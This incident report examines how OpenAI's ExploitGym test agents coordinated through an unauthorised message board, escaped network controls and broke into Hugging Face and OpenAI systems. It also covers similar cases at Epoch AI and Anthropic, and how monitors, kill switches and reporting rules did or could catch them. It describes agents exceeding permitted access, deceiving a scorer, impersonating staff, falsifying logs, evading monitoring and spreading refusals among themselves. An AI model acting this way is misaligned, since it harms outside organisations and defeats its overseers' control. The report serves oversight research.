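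By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They were a small part of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had started. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The agents coordinated by splitting up the work and agreeing on words for claiming a shared tool or asking others to wait. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Of 30 agents that METR chose at random, nine had received work from that agent, directly or through others. Some agents ran experiments to get results that would help the rest, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own tasks.

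Sharing a model probably made this easier. METR noticed that agents understood very terse messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the start of the attack quickly joined in, even though agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. A few refused, including one quoted in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that considered the attack "clearly unethical".

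The attack didn't help the agents. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce correct flags, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they got by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how this scorer worked, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't include such a check.

### What people saw before 20 July

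The table lists the signals that reached people and what those people concluded. It relies on OpenAI's account because METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the company's safeguards or its response.

| Date | Signal | Who saw it | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and internet access that the rules forbade | An internal team | OpenAI gives no conclusion; the leaders of the July response did not know about the board |
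| 27 June | Alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks a network for services it can connect to | On-call responders | Agents in an ExploitGym run were using the store as a message board; the run could continue |
| 4–5 July | The store stopped working, and an alert followed | Incident responders | Someone had gained administrator control of the store; staff repaired it and restarted testing |
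| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that AI agents had broken into its systems | OpenAI, along with the public | OpenAI might have lost data as a Hugging Face customer |
| 19 July | Alert about unusual identity-related requests connected with the store | OpenAI's security staff | ExploitGym agents were responsible; nothing pointed to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI | OpenAI's responders, then Hugging Face | Both companies were investigating the same incident |

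The board existed before the July test. On 12 May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking others to upload it. By 26 May, agents were using the store to reach the internet, helped partly by tips they had left for one another. That day, more than six weeks before the break-in, they also wrote to Hugging Face's site using credentials that people had accidentally made public. OpenAI has no evidence linking this activity to the later attack.

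The alert on 27 June came a day after agents first gained administrator rights over the store, and two weeks before the break-in. The responders traced the alert to the test and recognised that agents were using the store to communicate and to reach other parts of the network.

A week later, the agents' heavy use brought the store down. The responders found a user account and settings nobody at OpenAI had authorised. They closed the flaw behind the takeover, withdrew the credentials the agents had shared and rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the message board. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC, agents reached the internet again, and by the afternoon of 8 July they had a new board.

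OpenAI lists no alert between 5 and 19 July, a period that includes the whole attack on Hugging Face. The agents first extracted confidential data from one of Hugging Face's servers early on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face discovered the break-in by connecting several of its security alerts, which a language model sorts (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about two and a half days after the first extraction.

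Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, the last from the afternoon of 13 July, according to the company's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Hugging Face therefore had no obvious damage to alert it. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response somewhat.

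Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but not which model they ran on, although it had clues pointing to OpenAI. METR found that Hugging Face had rejected some of the agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. Hugging Face also found the name of OpenAI's store in its evidence.

OpenAI's agents had been hacking with their classifiers switched off. When the victim's investigators tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' classifiers blocked them because the logs were full of attack commands, so the investigators switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2.

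OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a worried customer. When OpenAI's own alert went off two days later, agents were already attacking OpenAI's internal systems. Some ran on a different research model and had picked up keys that earlier agents had left in the store. Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert. In those hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

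The two companies made the connection almost by accident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials OpenAI had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI says the same outside storage account also appeared in both investigations. They made this connection nine days after the first breach, 23 days after the June alert and nearly eight weeks after the internal team's sighting in May.

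### What nobody flagged and what staff misjudged

OpenAI's systems raised no alarm about the new message board, the renewed internet access or the attack. The company was already running chain-of-thought monitors on many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. On 9 July, an agent that OpenAI meant to keep offline tried to reach the internet. Network controls blocked the attempt, but the agent then found a way around them. OpenAI's timeline mentions no alert about the blocked attempt.

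A much simpler monitor might have detected the board. Agents needed the store only to install software, so a daily count of what they added to it would probably have shown that something was wrong without anyone reading a transcript. The part of the store that held the board contained about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million of these were messages or pieces of files that agents had sent each other, and METR estimated from a sample that fewer than 5% of the rest came from ordinary use. The agents' activity was heavy enough to crash the store in July, but only the crash got attention.

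The signals in May, June and early July reached people who could have acted. The on-call staff in June had the best information. They knew that agents in a hacking test were communicating through a channel nobody had given them, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents still seemed to be misbehaving only inside OpenAI's own network, so the staff may have taken this for elaborate cheating. If so, they judged the danger only by what the agents had already done.

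In July the responders treated the takeover as a flaw in the store. Their repair blocked the agents' route to administrator rights, but the agents still had impossible tasks and the same habits, and they found other weaknesses within days. OpenAI later acknowledged that this kind of behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that responding to it may require several specialist teams.

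Nobody connected the sightings either. A team saw the board in May and on-call staff saw it in June, but the leaders of the July response did not know it existed or understand why it mattered. Cross-account monitoring wouldn't have helped with this, because the problem was that information didn't pass between colleagues.

OpenAI concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", though in its technical report, published the same day, it says only that they "could have" done so.

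That difference may matter in court. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The suit alleges that OpenAI didn't detect the attack itself and had overlooked earlier warnings about agents escaping, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri rejected the accusations as the suit presents them. He pointed to the company's new safeguards and published reports, and objected that the suit singles out OpenAI for risks the whole industry faces. However, OpenAI's own timeline supports the allegation that it didn't detect the attack as it happened.

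YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. If that is right, staff had many more warnings than the table lists. It could also help explain why the June alert caused so little concern, since people who often see agents exceed their limits may come to treat it as routine.

### Would OpenAI's monitors have caught it?

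OpenAI claims that the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses would have paged its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". The timing is plausible, because agents reached the internet about three days before the breach and had a new message board about two and a half days before it. They also wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI found them "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the scorer, and METR found that they showed little interest in disguising that reasoning.

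The group's size would also have made it easier to detect. Within six hours of the first message on the main board, and roughly two days before the breach, 76 agents had posted there. If a monitor had a 1% chance of flagging each agent, and its misses were independent, it would have had about a 53% chance of flagging at least one.

But OpenAI tested its monitoring on an incident it had already studied. To review past runs, it had improved its monitors' ability to find the kinds of behaviour seen in this attack. If its current system includes those improvements, the result is weak evidence of how that system would handle an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.

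OpenAI also gives no false-positive rate. Agents in a hacking test constantly write about breaking into things, so the monitor has to distinguish the assigned break-in from unauthorized ones. If it wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 agents in such a test, staff would receive 200 false alarms.

Someone would still have had to act on the page, and the June alert had not led anyone to stop the run. OpenAI now expects responders to pause a run if they cannot rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes, but it claims only that the monitor would have paged someone. That claim also covers only the Hugging Face breach. About 44 hours earlier, agents had broken into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, so a warning a day or so before the Hugging Face breach would have come too late for that customer.

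METR did not test the claim and hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication. Its own experience suggests some caution about monitors of this kind. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The agent analysing the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR thinks better instructions would partly solve such problems.

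The transcripts are slightly unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified some recorded tool calls in about 7% of them, apparently as small tests. OpenAI, however, says that none of the attempts at falsification it observed affected the logs its monitors see.

OpenAI's other claim, that the safeguards on its products would have flagged the runs, is weaker evidence, because its classifiers would also have flagged an honest attempt at the test. METR thinks the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the attack's actions, though it didn't examine this. Blocking them could well have protected Hugging Face, but OpenAI wouldn't have learned from it that its agents were working together. The messages that started both boards asked for a missing file and for ideas about a task, and a classifier for dangerous requests would be unlikely to flag either.

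In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that agents' tendency to attack targets outside their task can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that customers get. For misbehaviour that originates with the model, this matters more than the classifiers, because it reduces the number of attempts. But customers can write different instructions or run the agent with other software. If one agent in 1,000 would otherwise misbehave on a certain kind of task, a hundredfold reduction would still leave ten cases per million such tasks.

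OpenAI ran all of these tests afterwards, on its own systems. During the incident, the agents worked in a research environment without the product safeguards or the chain-of-thought monitors, so the delay in July can't show how well either would have worked.

### Who noticed in other cases

According to *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in late September. Few of these have a public record of how somebody noticed them. The table compares the Hugging Face attack with four better-known cases.

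| Case | Agents involved | Customer traffic? | Who noticed first | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | About 700 in the attack, 1,200 on the board | No, an internal test | Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off access after about two and a half days; OpenAI recognised its agents after nine |
| Three organisations breached by Claude models, from April | One in each incident | No, evaluations | Anthropic, when it reviewed old evaluations after OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the earliest |
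| Australian government server | One | No, testing | Unclear | Unclear |
| Epoch AI's website, October | About 40 | Probably, since an outside company ran the agents | Epoch AI, the target | While the agents were still active |
| Scripts to copy email, autumn | One | Unclear | Unclear; OpenAI disclosed it | Public within a few weeks |

For Anthropic, as for OpenAI, the decisive prompt to investigate came from outside the company. A provider can search its old evaluations quickly once it knows what to look for, but by then the behaviour of Anthropic's models had gone undetected for months, with no group activity to draw attention to it.

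The Australian case also seems to have involved one agent. An OpenAI agent read non-public files on an internal government server and wrote files to it, according to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026). Australia was conducting a forensic investigation at the end of September. If the agent acted alone, a monitor that looks for groups would not have helped, but a monitor that compared the agent's actions with its task could have.

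On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that, after a context reset, an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unapproved recipient. The agent never ran the scripts. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI's view that training the model to resist prompt injection may have caused this behaviour.

The scripts never ran, so no outside victim could have reported them. Someone could have noticed them only by reading what the agent wrote or finding the files. If OpenAI is right about the cause, the same training could lead other agents running on the model to write similar scripts, and the company could search its records for them.

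Groups can also form without attacking anything. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes agents that spread a refusal to one another through a shared notebook. An abuse classifier would be unlikely to flag this, because providers want models to refuse harmful requests. To recognise the problem, a monitor would have to detect that an agent had refused because of another agent's note rather than its user's request.

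Improvised communication channels do not seem to be rare among agents. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models in the Hugging Face attack had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. METR also cites reports of such boards among other companies' agents.

### Forty agents at Epoch AI

The case closest to ordinary customer use happened on 20 October. Trajectory Labs, a research company, was testing how agents behave when a task has no solution. It asked them for official answers to problems that do not exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark owned by the research organisation Epoch AI, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. About 40 agents then began searching Epoch AI's live website for administrators' passwords and private evaluation records, according to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*.

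Epoch AI noticed the activity and set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours, Epoch AI recorded 487 messages and 36,411 requests to a test address it had prepared, more than three a second. The agents also made over 200 attempts to reach FrontierMath's evaluation logs, and some claimed to be Epoch AI staff. When Trajectory Labs moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real one.

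Trajectory Labs says it never told the agents to hack anything or impersonate anyone, so the case falls somewhere between misuse and misbehaviour that originated with the models. The agents had a legitimate but impossible task, as many did in ExploitGym, and were under strong pressure to continue. Because they had the same task and instructions, they could have acted alike without exchanging anything. The available details don't show whether they were coordinating.

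The provider would have been Google, since Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon. If the agents used ordinary accounts, Google could have linked them easily, because they all worked for one customer. But an investigator would probably have suspected that customer first, because of the instructions never to give up.

Epoch AI could not confirm which model had attacked it and had to rely on Trajectory Labs' account. Hugging Face had the same problem in July. A target that notices an attack may therefore not know which provider to warn, and if it publishes what it knows, the provider may not recognise its own agents in the description. OpenAI read Hugging Face's announcement and contacted the company the next day, but did not realise the agents were its own until three days later, when a set of credentials matched.

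## What a provider does after an alert

On 20 July, OpenAI recognised that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents were part of an internal test, so there was no customer to ban, and OpenAI had to stop the test, the model behind it and everything else that ran on that model. If the agents had been working for customers, OpenAI would have faced the same problem with far more people depending on the model.

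### Banning a customer or stopping a model

In a misuse case, investigators review the evidence, ban the accounts they have linked, warn the victims, share details such as web domains with other companies, and use the case to retrain classifiers. Most of the harm from these steps falls on the people who broke the rules. If the investigators are wrong, an innocent customer loses access until somebody corrects the mistake.

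Some of these steps also help when the model is at fault. Victims still need a warning, and a retrained classifier may block the same action next time. But banning a customer leaves the model running for everyone else, so the provider has to restrict the agents or the model instead, which affects customers who have done nothing wrong.

| Response | What it stops | Cost to ordinary customers |
|---|---|---|
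| Block a tool call | One action, though the agent may try another route | A false alarm interrupts a step of legitimate work |
| End the session | One agent | Lost work, or a half-finished job to clean up |
| Withdraw a tool, such as web access | One kind of action by every agent | Agents that need the tool can't do their jobs |
| Return to an older model | The fault, if the older model doesn't share it | Weaker results, and software that customers have to test again |
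| Stop the model everywhere | Everything the model does on the provider's servers | Products built on the model fail until customers switch to another |

Suppose 400 of a fleet's 10 million daily sessions misbehave. Stopping the model for a day would prevent all 400, but it would also interrupt about 25,000 harmless sessions for each bad one. A classifier that wrongly blocks something in 0.1% of sessions would interrupt about 25 harmless sessions for each bad one, assuming it caught all 400. Stopping the model would be hard to justify if the agents were disabling some safety tests. It would make more sense if they were breaking into hospitals, or if no classifier could recognise what they were doing.

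Returning to an older model worked for the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, because the fault came with the latest update. It would have worked less well for the habit of mentioning goblins, which several of OpenAI's models in a row had. A provider may also be unable to stop a model everywhere by itself. Amazon runs the models on Bedrock in its own accounts, so a provider would need Amazon's help to stop one there. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

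None of these measures repairs the model. To repair it, the provider has to find out what taught it the behaviour. In April 2026 Anthropic froze all changes to the practice tasks it used in reinforcement learning for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as loopholes and broken instructions, and put the flagged tasks back only after fixing them.

Anthropic later trained a model on 80 sets of practice tasks that it knew models could cheat on. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems. It misbehaved more than several released models did, and more than it had before that training. Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause of such behaviour. But if a provider blocks the bad actions and keeps training on faulty tasks, its next model may learn the same behaviour.

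### Containing the July agents

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July, before it knew of any link to Hugging Face. The rest of the containment took ten days.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 19 July | Began stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Disabled 311 areas of the software store that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts they had created, and blocked new ExploitGym runs |
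| By 23 July | Reported that it had shut down all workloads using the research model's family, and locked the models' weights |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference (running a model to produce output) for the research model and models derived from it |
| 29 July | Found and shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family |

The last entry shows how hard it is to stop a model everywhere, even inside one company. Six days earlier, staff had reported that the whole model family was shut down. The remaining checkpoint had little traffic, which may be why they missed it. By comparison, the agents had needed less than 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face server to controlling parts of several clusters.

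Stopping the model was also not enough, because agents running on another model had already used keys that the first model's agents had left behind. So OpenAI rebuilt the affected systems and removed the software store from its research environment.

This was a drastic response, but it would have affected few people outside OpenAI. The main model had only a few users, all OpenAI staff. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, was still on sale in August with its normal safeguards. The case therefore provides little evidence of how quickly OpenAI would withdraw a model that millions of customers were using.

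Most of the disruption was to research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

### New rules for stopping a run

OpenAI's classifiers check the model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send a notification within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. Under its August rules, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

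If each step took its full 30 minutes, the agents could keep working for an hour. On 19 July, agents read OpenAI's stored secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alert. A one-hour limit would have stopped them before they read the secrets, provided the responders had worked out by then which run to pause.

OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate. The list includes unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs, so a discovery like the message board would count as a warning sign by itself. OpenAI is clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and it eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically.

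The company requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. On 7 August it extended the requirement to all tool use by Astra, which had no customers yet. It is unclear from the rules whether a customer's agent could set off the same page. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, so extending it to customers would be expensive.

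Paging rules don't help with behaviour that never reaches the monitor. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in October METR and Redwood Research disclosed a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. They had found it in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

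Under the measures Anthropic announced on 31 August, its classifier for test environments stops the task before it alerts a person. A false alarm ruins a test run, but the agent can't continue while staff discuss the alert. Stopping the task first is an easier choice in testing, where researchers can run the task again, than when a customer is in the middle of a payroll run.

Anthropic also paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. By the end of August the tests had resumed, but some training tasks were still waiting for a manual review or a better classifier. Outside testers must now agree to give their monitor the limits of each exercise and to end any run that breaks them. Anthropic also asks them to confirm that each task has a solution.

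### The September pause and its present status

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the decision to 25 September, hours after the company disclosed incidents involving government websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to a separate escape on 20 September, when a research model in training reached the internet, and adds that OpenAI's kill switch failed.

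OpenAI says training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which supports the earlier date (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environment. They escaped from sandboxes, reached the internet and found ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. OpenAI found no easy way for the agents to reach the internet while hidden from its monitors.

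The company now trains these models without internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that this will continue until the company considers its safeguards adequate. But OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* distinguishes these research settings from those where customers use its released models. Many customers need agents that can browse the web, so OpenAI couldn't simply apply the same restriction there.

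In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes how it works. Each job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model must get permission from Control Room before producing an answer. If staff or a monitoring model stops the job, Control Room no longer grants permission. The job can continue for up to 35 seconds after a stop because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room itself fails, frontier research models stop answering until it recovers.

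OpenAI credits a monitoring model with detecting the September escape. If TechSpot is right about the kill switch, the weak point that time was stopping the model, which is Control Room's purpose. A similar switch for customers would be riskier, since a fault in it could cut off every customer at once.

Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the pause is over and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a general halt by 24 November. OpenAI had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety criteria, then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Anthropic had postponed a stage of training to strengthen security.

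### Which incidents a provider must report

The European Union, California and New York each require AI developers to report certain incidents. Under these rules, how much harm the agents did matters more than whether they acted unprompted or together.

| Rules | Whom the provider must tell | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
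| EU code of practice | The same | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |

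Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to the most capable general-purpose models. Article 3 defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not require a malicious user, so unprompted behaviour can qualify. Coordination is not a separate ground for reporting.

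The code of practice is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. The category of incidents that must be reported within five days includes cyberattacks, so it best fits the Hugging Face break-in. If the five days started on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, the report would have been due by 25 July. However, the Act exempts research and testing of models before they go on the market. OpenAI could argue that this exemption covers the research model, but the argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

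SB 53 covers four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is death or bodily injury caused by tampering with or stealing a model's weights, and the second is death or bodily injury caused by loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The July attack doesn't seem to fit any of these three.

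The fourth is a closer fit. It covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July agents got around OpenAI's controls, and the test they were taking, ExploitGym, is designed to test hacking rather than deception. But they were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer, and lawyers could disagree about whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack was therefore arguably, but not clearly, reportable in California.

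In 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed in 2026 largely adopted California's definition instead.

Under all three sets of rules, the four hundred disabled safety tests would probably go unreported unless disabling one of them led to serious harm. Most of the reporting deadlines also depend on what the provider knows, so a provider that blames a customer or a stolen key for an attack by its own model may never file a report about the model. California also lets members of the public report incidents, so a victim could report the attack there.

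Officials can also ask for information after an incident becomes public. In August, 15 state attorneys general called on OpenAI to release more details about the July attack, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

### Warning victims and other providers

Providers already warn some of the organisations their agents affect, whether or not an AI law requires it. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In September it warned the federal agencies whose websites its agents had used in unexpected ways. In one case, agents went beyond their instructions by taking freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posting it elsewhere. The commission said the agents had not accessed any nonpublic information, so the case probably wouldn't count as a serious incident under any of the three sets of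 rules.

Warnings between AI companies are harder to trace. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. Companies do pass on leads about people, as OpenAI did when it tipped off Anthropic about a banned propagandist. Names, payment records and web addresses are useful in such cases. To check for a shared fault in their models, other providers would instead need to know what the agents did and which tasks led them to do it.

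There is an established procedure for handling software flaws. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, the maker of OpenAI's internal software store, about the weakness that agents had used to gain administrator rights. JFrog could then work on a repair.

Anthropic seems to have had no such early warning about the agents' behaviour, since it began checking its own evaluations only after OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July. It later built simulations to test its models, using details that OpenAI had published. If OpenAI had warned Anthropic in late May, when OpenAI's staff first saw the message board, Anthropic might have begun checking almost two months earlier.
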